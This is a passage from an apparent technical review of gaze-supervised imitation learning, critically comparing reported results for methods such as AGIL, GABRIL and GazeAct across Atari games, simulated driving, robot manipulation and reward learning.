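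| Training method | Ranking, with shortcut | Overlap, with shortcut | Ranking, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

GradMask produced the best overlap, but its test performance was no better than guessing. ActDiff performed best, though its overlap was slightly lower than ordinary training's. ActDiff's overlap looked no better when measured by hiding parts of the image, which tests more directly what the output depends on. When the data contained no shortcut, restricting networks to marked areas with ActDiff or the shuffled images made them considerably worse.

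Maps and performance did improve together in an artificial task, where networks had to count crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a corner. Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor performance on real images may not always come from one part of the image. The angle from which an X-ray is taken, for example, affects the whole picture, including the marked region. A brake lamp is confined to one area, like the box in the corner, so gaze losses are more likely to help with it than with confounders that affect the whole image. Viviano and colleagues used small data sets and strong shortcuts, and they don't claim that maps and performance are unrelated in general.

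The results also suggest that a loss like Biswas and colleagues' may be better than one that compares maps. Like ActDiff, their loss changes parts of the image and limits how much those changes affect the network.

Better performance doesn't show that the marked regions mattered. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined two methods for answering questions about pictures that train a network to be sensitive to regions people consider relevant. On a test where the usual answers differ from those in training, the methods raised accuracy from 40.1 per cent to 48.2 and 49.1. But accuracy also improved with random regions, even when the regions changed on every pass through the data. The two methods lowered accuracy on the training data from 84 per cent to about 75, so they may have helped mainly by making it harder for the network to memorize common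 answers.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues in response that poor data hid the benefit of marking the right regions. Many questions depended on visual information that the network didn't receive. Matching objects to marked regions by location also labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when matching by meaning. A blurred gaze spot can similarly include irrelevant objects nearby. The result with random regions still shows that a gaze loss needs to be compared with meaningless maps. Pani and colleagues did this by also training on uniform and centred maps.

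With accurate marks, alignment and faithfulness can improve together. Hundal and colleagues trained image classifiers with masks that outline the object, encouraging attention inside the outline and discouraging it outside. This greatly improved alignment and raised faithfulness by over 35 per cent compared with training on regions that another model had estimated, while performance on new images was similar or better. But outlines are more complete than gaze maps. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) treats human marks as possibly incomplete and doesn't force the network to match them everywhere, which seems a sensible precaution with gaze too.

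The most direct test of the sixth premise would be to switch only the lamp in a test image and see whether the network's action changes. Saran and colleagues did something similar. They point out that a matching activation map shows only that the layer they trained behaves as expected, so they also applied the blurring test that Guo and colleagues used on game-playing agents, which measures what the whole network's output depends on. In a Breakout example, the output of the network trained with gaze depended on the ball, as it should. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, the human gaze map had two bright areas and the network failed to attend to both. Biswas and colleagues compared the same kind of measurement with human gaze in simulated driving. The overlap rose from 0.12 without gaze supervision to 0.18 with it, so the network came only a little closer to using what the drivers looked at.

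## Results in Atari games and simulated driving

Researchers mostly judge a gaze loss by whether the policy plays or drives better. Early papers on Atari games reported very large improvements. A broader comparison in 2025 found much smaller ones, and in the ordinary versions of the games, a method that uses no gaze data did as well as the new gaze loss.

### Early gains and later measurements

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues compared AGIL with behavioural cloning in eight games, and AGIL scored higher in all of them. The median gain was 51 per cent, and gains ranged from 3 per cent in Freeway to 1,144 per cent in Breakout. The Breakout gain is so large in percentage terms because cloning scored only 1.6 there. AGIL scored 19.9, and the best human score in the recordings was 508.

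Saran and colleagues added their coverage loss to behavioural cloning in 20 games. With 15 minutes of recorded play per game, the loss improved scores by an average of 95 per cent. More than half of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. Scores in the other 19 games improved by an average of 42 per cent.

They also tried a form of cloning that has to work out the player's actions from the images. With 300 minutes of play per game, the coverage loss improved its performance by 344 per cent, or by 101 per cent if Centipede is excluded. But these policies were weak. In Ms. Pac-Man, the one trained with gaze scored 210 points in all 30 test episodes, while ordinary cloning averaged 1,200 on the same amount of data.

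In one of two controls, Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze map with a map of whatever had moved in the last few frames. With 300 minutes of play, the motion map improved the second form of cloning by 213 per cent, compared with 344 per cent for the gaze map. Centipede accounts for the whole difference. On the 16 other games with percentages for both maps, each map improved cloning by 108 per cent.

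The other control tested AGIL, which has a second stack of layers for the image darkened by the gaze map. Saran and colleagues gave that stack the ordinary image instead. With 300 minutes of play, this larger network improved on cloning by 28 per cent without any gaze, compared with 52 per cent for AGIL. About half of AGIL's gain in their tests therefore seems to come from the extra layers.

Two later papers also compared AGIL with cloning. Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used their own recordings. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used one player's recordings from Atari-HEAD, whereas Saran and colleagues had used the whole set. The table shows AGIL's gain over cloning in the five games that appear in both the original paper and later ones.

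| Game | Original, 2018 | Saran, 2020 | Banayeeanzade, 2025 | Prabhakar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,144% | 112% | −9% | not tested |
| Seaquest | 213% | 152% | 15% | 39% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 64% | 6% | 16% | not tested |
| Enduro | 23% | −28% | 1% | not tested |
| Freeway | 3% | 5% | 7% | −2% |

The gain from the coverage loss shrank even more. On the eleven games tested in both papers, Saran and colleagues found an average gain of 70 per cent (with 300 minutes of play), while Banayeeanzade and colleagues found 2 per cent, so the choice of games can't explain the difference.

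Luck may explain some of it. Saran and colleagues tried seven strengths of the gaze loss. If they kept the best one for each game, they would have found a gain even with a useless loss. For example, if scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the best of seven runs would beat a single run by about 27 per cent on average. Banayeeanzade and colleagues may also have got less out of the older methods than their inventors did, although they report searching for good settings for every method.

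### Fifteen games, eight models per method

The 2025 comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues is the most careful one for Atari. They recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 games. For each method and game, they trained eight models and tested each in 100 episodes. They did this for the normal games and for a confounded version, in which the image also contains a marker showing the previous action, as de Haan and colleagues had done earlier in Pong.

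The table includes two methods not described earlier. ViSaRL gives the policy the gaze map as an extra input. OREO, which uses no gaze, learns to divide images into object-like parts and hides some at random during training, so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one object. Each figure in the table is a method's improvement over behavioural cloning, averaged over the 15 games.

| Method | Uses gaze | Normal games | Confounded games |
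|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Yes | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| Contrastive loss | Yes | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Coverage loss | Yes | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| GRIL | Yes | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO with GABRIL | Yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout with GABRIL | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |

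GABRIL's gain is modest but probably real. The method beat cloning in 12 of the 15 normal games. If gaze made no difference, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would happen by luck less than 4 per cent of the time (two-sided sign test). In the other three games, Assault, Enduro and Road Runner, the gaze loss lowered the score by 1 to 3.5 per cent. In the confounded games, it lowered only the Road Runner score, by 0.1 per cent. Drops this small may be noise.

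Other uses of gaze lowered scores more in some games. ViSaRL cut the Breakout score from 6.8 to 1.6, and gaze-modulated dropout cut the Demon Attack score from 734 to 491.

According to the abstract, GABRIL's improvement over cloning is "around 179% more" than that of other methods. This figure compares improvements rather than scores, which makes the difference sound much larger than it is. If we set cloning's score in each normal game at 100, GABRIL averages 113 and GRIL, the best of the other methods that add a loss, averages 105. GABRIL's improvement is then 150 per cent greater than GRIL's, but its score is only 7 per cent higher. In the confounded games, its improvement is 112 per cent greater and its score 13 per cent higher. The published averages don't give 179 per cent in either case. GABRIL's improvement is 35 per cent greater than that of gaze-modulated dropout in the normal games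 and 51 per cent greater in the confounded ones.

OREO, which hides objects and needs no eye tracker, is the harder method for gaze supervision to beat. It matched GABRIL's average in the normal games and scored higher in nine of the 15. Adding GABRIL to OREO raised the gain from 13.0 to 21.9 per cent, so the gaze loss seems to contribute something that hiding objects doesn't.

Part of the benefit may come from making the recordings harder to memorize rather than from showing the network where to look. That seems to have happened when researchers trained question-answering networks on random regions. GABRIL combined just as well with gaze-modulated dropout, even though both use the same gaze. In the normal games, their separate gains add up to 22.6 per cent, and together they gained 22.7 per cent. If each worked by showing the network the right places, adding the second should have helped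 less than using it alone. In the confounded games the gains did overlap, as the combination gained 32.7 per cent while the separate gains add up to 45 per cent.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained GABRIL with all the recorded play but only some of the gaze, and report that it performs "reasonably well" with a fifth of the gaze data. That would greatly reduce the effort of collecting gaze data. However, they tried this only in Demon Attack and Seaquest, the two normal games in which GABRIL had gained most (53 and 33 per cent). In a game where the full gaze data gained only a few per cent, it would be hard to tell whether a fifth of it was enough. The error bars in their plots also show only a fifth of the true standard deviation, so the results look steadier than they are.

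The published scores don't clearly support their doubts about the skill of the Atari-HEAD players. In the 11 games that both papers tested, cloning scored higher with the new recordings in five and with the old ones in six. In Road Runner, for example, it scored 13,118 with the new recordings and 29,433 with the old. The comparison is rough, because Saran and colleagues had about four times as much play per game and the two papers used different networks and game settings. Still, it gives little reason to dismiss the older gaze data.

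### The marker that players never saw

GABRIL's clearest advantage over OREO is in the confounded games. On average, the marker in those games lowered cloning's score by 30 per cent, OREO's by 31 per cent and GABRIL's by 22 per cent, compared with the versions without it. By this measure, the gaze loss prevented about a quarter of the drop in score.

The players almost certainly never saw the marker. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe only one set of Atari recordings on their project page and use it for both versions of the games. Their paper, *GABRIL*, describes "artificially appending" the previous action to the training images. A follow-up paper, *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. Its team, which includes all four people who wrote *GABRIL*, drew icons onto driving videos that had already been recorded and cited *GABRIL* as an earlier example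 of this strategy. In Saran and colleagues' version of the test, the players certainly didn't see the past actions, because the researchers printed them over frames from an existing public data set.

GABRIL added the marker after recording the player's gaze, so the player never saw it. In the caption to its example, the human operator "ignores the confounding distractors", but this player had none to ignore. GABRIL's proof assumes that confounders don't affect gaze, and adding the marker afterwards guarantees this. The test therefore shows what a gaze loss can do with ideal gaze, but not whether real gaze would be ideal if the marker were visible.

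There is good reason to doubt that gaze would be reliable supervision if players could see a marker that changes with every new action. The marker could draw their eyes, as a brake lamp does when it comes on, at least until they got used to it. Researchers could test this by showing the marker to only half of the players and training policies on each group's gaze.

This test may not require gaze data. In the driving videos, the icons run along the top margin of every frame, so a gaze loss could suppress them with any map that was dark at the top, including one that marked the middle of the picture regardless of where the driver looked. The same would be true of the Atari marker if it stays in a corner.

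In Saran and colleagues' own confounded test, the coverage loss beat cloning by an average of 571 per cent, but most of that comes from one game, Hero, where the score rose from 110 to 10,038. Without Hero, the average is 100 per cent. In the confounded games of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, the same loss gained 0.8 per cent.

The normal games don't have this problem, because the players saw everything that the policy receives as input. GABRIL's 13 per cent in those games is better evidence about real gaze, but it doesn't show that the loss worked by correcting causal confusion, since nobody identified a misleading cue in them.

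### Driving with and without gaze

Biswas and colleagues began with a flawed driving policy that had learned from a rule-based program. It sometimes stopped at a red light, then set off when the opposing traffic moved, though the light was still red. They blurred parts of the image at one red light to find which areas influenced the policy most, and these included the base of the traffic light.

They trained this policy further on about 70 minutes of human driving in a virtual-reality simulator, with and without their contrastive gaze loss. On a standard set of long test routes, the original policy had a driving score of 7.01 out of 100. Training on the human driving alone raised the score to 7.81, and adding the gaze loss raised it to 9.61.

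The 23 per cent improvement from 7.81 to 9.61 isolates the effect of gaze, because both policies had the same recordings. But all three policies drove badly, and Biswas and colleagues give no error range. They also don't say whether the policy trained on gaze ran fewer red lights, which would have been the most direct sign that gaze had corrected the mistake they started from.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL in the same simulator, CARLA. From a benchmark of 44 driving tasks, they chose the ten that seemed most likely to produce causal confusion and recorded 20 drives for each, 71 minutes in all. GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2 per cent on routes from the recordings and 8.5 per cent on unseen routes, more than any other method, and the contrastive loss came second.

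The driving results come from only one trained model per method, compared with eight for Atari, so a lucky training run could account for the order of the methods. The driving comparison also excludes OREO because that method trains slowly. This leaves no rival that works without gaze, although OREO had matched GABRIL in the normal Atari games.

The recordings are cleaner than most drivers would produce because Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded poor episodes and those in which the driver was distracted. They kept only complete drives without collisions. They don't report how many episodes they discarded or how they identified distraction.

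Removing bad driving helps every method, since they all copy the driver's actions, but removing distracted episodes helps gaze methods in particular, because distracted drivers are most likely to look at something irrelevant. GABRIL's results therefore apply to gaze that someone has already checked. A company that collected gaze from ordinary drivers would have to do the same checking or accept a weaker signal.

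Biswas and colleagues instead dropped some routes and participants because of motion sickness or recording faults, and only accepted people who had held a driving licence for at least a year. Seven drivers completed the study, and 17 routes remained. Judging by their description, moments of distraction stayed in the data, so their small gain may be a better guide to how much unfiltered gaze helps.

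### Marking objects instead of gaze

Gong and colleagues asked whether the driving policy needs gaze. They used GABRIL's driving recordings but made the maps with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The model describes the task from a sample of frames and lists the objects that might appear. A detector finds those objects in every frame, and the model then selects those that mattered for the driver's actions. The map has a blurred spot on each selected object and fainter spots where it was in the previous four frames.

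| Training | Familiar routes | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| Best gaze method | about 60 | about 28 |
| Object maps | 62.4 | 30.2 |

The driving scores in each column come from 20 test drives. Object maps scored higher than the best gaze method, but by less than the standard errors on their own scores, which are 3.9 and 2.8 points. It is safer to conclude that a program's choice of objects worked about as well as recorded gaze. Both did much better than cloning, and the best gaze method gained more here than the GABRIL paper had reported for driving.

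Gong and colleagues also changed the loss, so the comparison isn't only between two kinds of map. Their loss penalizes responses outside the marked areas but doesn't require the network to match the map inside them. When they marked only the objects in the current frame, instead of spreading the map over time, the score on familiar routes fell to 49.8, barely above cloning. That drop was larger than the difference in score between using objects and using gaze.

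Object maps avoid some weaknesses of gaze. They can include a cyclist whom the driver follows in her peripheral vision, and they don't depend on an eye tracker's accuracy. However, the vision-language model that selects the important objects has access to the driver's action, so it may pick objects that plausibly explain the action but had nothing to do with her decision.

Prabhakar and colleagues combined information about objects with gaze in three Atari games. Their system, GRAIL, converts each image into statements such as "the player is close to an enemy" and assigns each a probability. It multiplies each probability by the share of predicted gaze that falls on the objects in the statement, then applies hand-written rules whose weights it learns from human play. They also ran the system without gaze, which shows how much gaze contributes.

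| Game | Cloning | Cloning with a gaze mask | Rules without gaze | Rules with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 | 251 | 2,519 | 6,308 |
| Seaquest | 139 | 182 | 454 | 502 |
| Freeway | 29.7 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

Using gaze more than doubled the score in Asterix. The difference in Seaquest is small compared with the variation between episodes and could be due to chance. In Asterix and Freeway, masking the image itself with predicted gaze made ordinary behavioral cloning worse, so whether gaze helped or hurt depended on where in the system it was used.

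Without gaze, the Asterix rules also got worse as the training data grew. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the system was picking up accidental patterns and that gaze prevented this. That may well be true, but they didn't compare gaze with another way of selecting a few objects. In these games, the objects nearest the player's character are often the urgent ones, and a program can find those without gaze.

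None of these Atari and driving papers trained a policy on random maps, or on the uniform and centred maps that Pani and colleagues tried with a robot. An even better control would be shuffled gaze, which pairs each frame with a real gaze map from a different moment of the same game. Shuffling preserves the player's general habits, such as looking near the middle, but breaks the connection with what is happening on the screen. If shuffled gaze worked as well as the original, the policy would have learned only which parts of the screen usually matter.

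## Results in robot manipulation

Training on gaze has raised success rates on real robots, and the largest experiment has controls that the Atari and driving papers lack. In that experiment, Pani and colleagues, who collected the GazeAct data set, trained robot policies on recorded gaze, on predicted gaze and on two kinds of map that carry no information about the task. Recorded gaze did best of these on every task. They didn't test maps of the objects named in the instructions, which are much easier to produce and might have worked as well.

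### The GazeAct experiment

Twenty people each recorded 15 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or moving a book to a shelf. The operator watched a screen that showed one of the robot's three camera views, from above or from either wrist, and could switch between them. An eye tracker sampled gaze on the screen 300 times a second.

The researchers trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on the same demonstrations with and without a gaze loss. They then tested each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks. In half of the attempts, objects had moved or changed appearance, or new distractors were nearby.

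| Scenes | Success without gaze | Success with gaze | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 55.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 |
| Changed | 40.3% | 50.3% | 10.0 |
| All | 48.1% | 58.6% | 10.5 |

The version trained with gaze did better on all 18 tasks, by 3 points for hammering a nail and by 25 for putting a cup on a plate. Luck in the individual attempts can't plausibly explain that. Pani and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so if one trained model served all the tasks, a lucky run might explain the gains. But training with gaze also improved a second model, OpenVLA, by about 10 points on six tasks, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

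When the scene changed, the ordinary policy lost 15.5 points and the gaze policy lost 16.5. Gaze therefore helped slightly less in the changed scenes, where misleading cues no longer go with the right action. It should have helped most there if it worked mainly by reducing causal confusion. Gaze evidently made the robot better at its tasks, but these results give little sign that it made the robot less dependent on irrelevant things. The changed scenes mix several kinds of change, so separate results for distractors might look different.

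### The two ablations

Pani and colleagues used six of the tasks to test how heavily training should weight the gaze loss and whether the map has to come from a person. The table gives the number of successes out of 100 attempts, with the weights in brackets. The last three columns seem to use the smallest weight.

| Task | No gaze loss | Recorded (0.001) | Recorded (0.01) | Recorded (10) | Predicted | Central | Uniform |
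|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate | 39 | 64 | 42 | 24 | 58 | 43 | 36 |
| Cup in container | 66 | 73 | 63 | 30 | 69 | 59 | 57 |
| Towel in basket | 78 | 90 | 72 | 40 | 80 | 73 | 62 |
| Cube on plate | 73 | 82 | 77 | 56 | 77 | 63 | 57 |
| Syringe on tray | 46 | 61 | 41 | 33 | 56 | 44 | 38 |
| Open rice cooker | 55 | 71 | 53 | 45 | 63 | 51 | 47 |
| Average | 59.5 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 38.0 | 67.2 | 55.5 | 49.5 |

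A light gaze loss helped on every task. Making it ten times heavier removed the average gain, and the heaviest setting was far worse than no gaze. One explanation is that a heavy loss enforces the negative inference, so the policy stops using things the operator saw only in peripheral vision, while a light loss lets it keep using whatever helps predict the action. But at a weight of 10, matching the gaze map may have dominated training so much that the policy learned its movements badly, in which case even a perfect map might have done harm.

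The six tasks also flatter gaze somewhat. Their average gain was 14 points, compared with just under 9 on the other twelve.

Predicted gaze came from a model that other researchers had trained on video filmed from people's own viewpoint. It delivered a little over half of the gain from recorded gaze:

$$\frac{67.2 - 59.5}{73.5 - 59.5} \approx 0.55$$

Recording gaze with an eye tracker rather than predicting it therefore added about 6 points. If recorded and predicted gaze were equally good, chance differences between attempts would produce a gap this large about 2 per cent of the time, so the advantage is probably real. But it is small enough that someone with an existing robot data set might reasonably use predicted gaze.

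The uniform map, which spreads attention evenly over the picture, lowered success by 10 points, and the central map lowered it by 4. These drops are evidence for the sixth premise, that training on the map changes what the model uses. If the movements didn't depend on the attention that the loss acts on, a bad map should have done little harm. The results also differ from those of the question-answering experiments in which random regions helped as much as the right ones.

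Both maps are rather easy for gaze to beat, though. A uniform map pushes the policy to spread its attention over the table and the walls, and neither map follows the objects. Shuffled gaze would be a harder test, and a map of the relevant objects would be harder still. The instruction to put the syringe on the tray names both objects, so a program could mark them in every frame. In driving, such object maps worked about as well as recorded gaze. Gaze might still add something on a robot, because it can show which object matters at the moment, or that the button is the part of the rice cooker to press. Nobody has measured how much of the 14 points depends on this extra information.

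### Moving gaze from one camera to another

Pani and colleagues estimated gaze for the two cameras that the operator wasn't watching. They used a depth measurement to place the gaze point in three-dimensional space, then calculated where it would appear in those cameras' pictures. The software then corrected the position by matching visual details between the pictures.

In 300 hand-checked frames, the correction cut the average error from 2.57 image patches to 1.36. If the image is 16 patches across, as in an example from Pani and Yang, the remaining error is about 8.5 per cent of the image's width. That seems accurate enough to locate a plate, but perhaps not a button.

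Averaged over five tasks, the transfer worked for 79 per cent of the left-wrist pictures and 71 per cent of the right-wrist ones. When it failed, training used a central map instead. If an operator watched only the overhead camera, gaze would have to be transferred to both wrist cameras, and about one in six of all the maps would be central.

This is a strange fallback, since central maps alone made the policy worse than no maps. Switching off the gaze loss for those pictures would be simple and might improve the results. The central map may do less harm on images from a wrist camera, which tends to point at whatever the gripper is approaching, but Pani and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of camera separately.

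### Training on predicted gaze alone

Pani and Yang had already applied the same loss in March 2026, using only predicted gaze. Most of their tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where average success over three training runs rose from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent. As on the real robot, the weighting mattered, and the two heavier settings gave 82.2 and 41.6 per cent.

They give results for each task in one part of LIBERO, where the robot has to fetch a bowl from different places.

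| Where the bowl is | Without gaze | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Between plate and ramekin | 83.3% | 100% |
| Next to ramekin | 85.7% | 100% |
| Table centre | 100% | 100% |
| On cookie box | 100% | 91.3% |
| In cabinet drawer | 80% | 73.3% |
| On ramekin | 100% | 100% |
| Next to cookie box | 100% | 100% |
| On stove | 90% | 90% |
| Next to plate | 50% | 100% |
| On wooden cabinet | 70.3% | 100% |
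| Average | 85.9% | 95.5% |

The ordinary policy did better on two tasks and tied on four. More than four fifths of the average gain came from two tasks, the one with the bowl next to the plate and the one with the bowl on the cabinet. In one failure that Pani and Yang illustrate, the policy attended to the cabinet handle when it should have been picking up the bowl. They suggest that a better gaze predictor would help.

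The choice of gaze predictor affected the results. With DeepGaze, which predicts where people look in a single still picture, average success was 86.3 per cent, almost the same as without gaze. The paper's own predictor, which did better, had learned from people carrying out tasks and used several frames at a time. Either difference could explain its advantage, but the result fits the evidence that people carrying out a task look at different things from people who are only viewing a picture.

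Adjusting the predictor using the gaze of people who watched the simulated tasks on a screen did not change the average (94.8 per cent), and the ordinary policy still did better on the same two tasks. Seven of the ten tasks were already at 100 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

Evidence from physical robots is more limited. Success rates rose from 32 to 44 per cent for placing a cube, from 64 to 72 for placing a cup and from 30 to 40 for placing several cups, but Pani and Yang don't say how many attempts these rates are based on. The supplement lists the lack of a physical test as a limitation, although it also contains pictures of the robot doing the tasks.

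The later paper also used LIBERO, but with the recorded gaze of people watching the demonstrations. Success on the bowl tasks rose from 57.9 to 69.6 per cent, so even spectators' gaze helped. But the ordinary policy had scored 28 points higher in the March paper after the same number of training steps. The later paper used a newer model and gaze from a single view, which may or may not explain the gap. Comparing success rates between the two papers would be unwise, as would attributing the difference in gains to the use of recorded rather than predicted gaze.

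### Cropping and sharpening the image

Other robot policies use gaze to decide which part of the image to process in detail. Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi began this work in *Using Human Gaze to Improve Robustness Against Irrelevant Objects in Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2020). According to Chuang and colleagues, the first policy from Kim's group received a crop around a predicted gaze point. A later one switched from a coarse view of the whole scene to a sharp crop when an action needed precision, which reduces the risk of cropping out something useful.

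Chuang and colleagues' policy gets fine detail only near the gaze point. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks and tested each policy 50 times. The table shows average results over the six tasks for the versions pretrained on ordinary photographs. The first two policies in the table don't use gaze.

| Image the policy receives | Patches | Success | Success with distractors |
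|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail everywhere | 324 | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| Coarse everywhere | 20 | 66.3% | 36.0% |
| Fine near gaze, from a separate gaze model | 20 | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| Fine near gaze, predicted along with the actions | 20 | 62.7% | 50.2% |

The policy with the separate gaze model clearly outperformed one that saw an evenly coarse image with the same number of patches, especially among distractors. It also slightly outperformed the policy that saw the whole image in fine detail, and used a fraction of the computation. But each figure is the best result from ten stages of training, so all are somewhat too high.

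On a real robot, the advantage disappeared. Over two tasks, with and without distractors, the policy with fine detail everywhere succeeded in 38.5 per cent of attempts and the gaze policy in 37.5 per cent. The gaze policy performed about as well with much less computation, but this doesn't show that gaze helped the robot find what mattered.

This approach did poorly in one simulated task, in which the robot had to shift its gaze from a package to a small hook and hang the package there. The policy that predicted gaze along with its actions succeeded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the one with fine detail everywhere. The hook was in the coarse part of the image, so the policy had trouble locating it when it needed to look there next.

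A useful comparison would be a policy that always keeps the middle of the image sharp. The operator's head movements steer the camera in this set-up, so the middle may often be close to the right place.

### Predicting a gaze point before acting

The model in *GazeVLA* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) first predicts the point where a person would look, then chooses the robot's movements based on that point. It learned from more than 150 million frames of people using their hands, then from a small number of human and robot demonstrations. The robot demonstrations contained no gaze data.

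In a pick-and-place task, the full model succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts and a version without the gaze step succeeded in 32. If the gaze step had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance nearly one time in five. Leaving out the first stage of training on human video reduced successes to 16 of 50, so the video seems to have contributed much more than the gaze step did.

Li and colleagues also replaced the predicted point while the robot was collecting fruit. The robot succeeded 65 per cent of the time with either the model's own prediction or real human gaze, 50 per cent with a point chosen by a vision-language model, 40 per cent with no point and 25 per cent with a random one. Its movements clearly depend on the point, whereas for most attention maps there is no such evidence of an effect on behaviour. It is less clear that gaze is better than other ways of choosing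 a point, because the model was trained on gaze and might have done as well with the other points if it had been trained on them.

*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses gaze as a live command. A person wearing glasses looks at one of several similar pieces of bread, and the robot picks up that one. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a model that relied on verbal instructions. The policy learned from objects and points that the researchers marked in the demonstrations afterwards, so the result provides little evidence about gaze as supervision. It does show that such marks can replace recorded gaze in training.

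### Robots that learn where to look

A robot can also learn where to look without any human gaze. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, built a mechanical eye that turns independently of the robot's arm. They recorded demonstrations with a 360-degree camera so they could later reconstruct the eye's view in any direction. One policy learns the arm's movements by behavioural cloning, and another steers the eye. The eye policy earns a reward when the arm policy accurately predicts the demonstrator's movements from the eye's view.

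The robot's eye learned to search for a towel, follow it as the arm picked it up, and then turn to the bucket where the towel had to go. This resembles how people's eyes move ahead of their hands. The robot completed the task in about 72 per cent of attempts, or 62 per cent if the eye hadn't first been trained to find objects.

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to finer work with two arms, such as putting a straw through the lid of a cup. The eye first learns to look at objects that a detector has found from a list of names, then learns which one to look at and when. Over seven real tasks, the robot averaged 66.5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a policy with the same pair of cameras but no gaze, and 52 per cent for one with a fixed camera and wrist cameras.

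Most of that gain may come from expressing the robot's movements relative to where it is looking, which a gaze loss doesn't do. This makes reaching for a cup on the left much like reaching for one on the right. When Hari and colleagues removed this feature in simulation, the robot did no better than the policy without gaze. Removing the sharper image at the point of gaze made no difference in simulation, but the real robot did 20 points worse without it.

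These results show that a robot can learn a useful way of looking without human gaze. Neither paper compares learned gaze with recorded human gaze on the same robot, so we can't conclude that learned gaze is better.

Learned gaze would probably fail in the brake lamp example, because the eye's reward depends on predicting recorded actions. An eye trained this way in a car would probably learn to watch the lamp. In one task, the newer robot sometimes looked at a pencil pouch that had been in roughly the same place in every demonstration, apparently using it as a landmark. Human gaze doesn't come from the same reward, so it could correct such habits. Leaving the lamp off the list of objects could also prevent the eye from watching it.

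### Why remote-control gaze helped one robot and hurt another

Gaze recorded during remote control helped in GazeAct, but in Ishida and colleagues' experiment it harmed performance so much that the robot never picked up the fork. No study has compared the two set-ups directly, so what follows is inference.

The results probably differ largely because the policies used gaze in different ways. The pattern that Ishida and colleagues added to the images could hide the fork, whereas the lightly weighted loss in GazeAct only makes an object slightly less prominent when the operator looks elsewhere. Pani and Yang tried both approaches in simulation with the same kind of predicted gaze. The loss raised success on the bowl tasks from 85.9 to 95.5 per cent, but sharpening the image around the gaze point and degrading the rest lowered it to 78.5 per cent.

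Altering the images can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern improved results when the gaze came from people working with their bare hands. Altering the images seems to make a policy more sensitive to the quality of the gaze, so that good gaze helps more and poor gaze hurts more.

The quality may have differed because the two groups had different views of the task. The people in the fork experiment watched the arm from a distance, while the GazeAct operators could switch to a camera on the robot's wrist, which shows the gripper and the object close together. The operators may have had less need to check the gripper, and when they did look at it, the object was more likely to fall within the same blurred spot. This is a guess, since Pani and colleagues don't report how often their operators looked at the gripper.

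Predicted gaze is a weaker explanation on its own, because it also helped in GazeAct. But GazeAct's predictor was trained on people acting in ordinary surroundings, probably mostly with their own hands. The predictor that failed with the fork was trained on a distant view of the arm, which may have made it unreliable on images from the robot's own camera.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations using existing recordings. They could train on the GazeAct demonstrations with the pattern in place of the loss to see how much depends on altering the images. They could also train on the fork demonstrations with a light loss to see whether gaze that often rests on the gripper can still help.

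## Gaze in reward learning

Gaze can also help train the reward models that score a system's behaviour. For example, a reward model might learn from drives that someone has ranked from worst to best. If careful drivers brake more, the brake lamp is on for longer in the better drives, and the model may learn to reward the lit lamp. A car that maximizes this reward could then score well by keeping the brake pressed. Gaze might prevent this by directing the reward model to the road ahead. Here gaze is a sign of relevance because it marks what the score should depend on.

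Some researchers use gaze as a sign of value instead. If a person compares two chatbot answers and looks longer at one, researchers training a reward model could count the extra time as evidence that she prefers it. This adds the assumption that people look longer at what they like, but they also look longer at what is confusing, surprising or hard to read. A driver's long look at a traffic light shows that the light matters, but not whether she likes what she sees.

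Reward models usually learn from pairs. If *r* is the score that the model gives, the probability that people prefer A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences.

### Ranked Atari games

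Saran, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the coverage loss, also added it to T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked recordings of play. The reward network compares short stretches from two recordings and learns to give a higher total reward to the stretch from the higher-ranked one. An agent then learns the game by trial and error, using the learned reward instead of the game score. The recordings were ranked by the players' game scores, and the gaze maps came from a model trained on the Atari-HEAD players' gaze.

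The table shows the agents' scores in nine of the 20 games.

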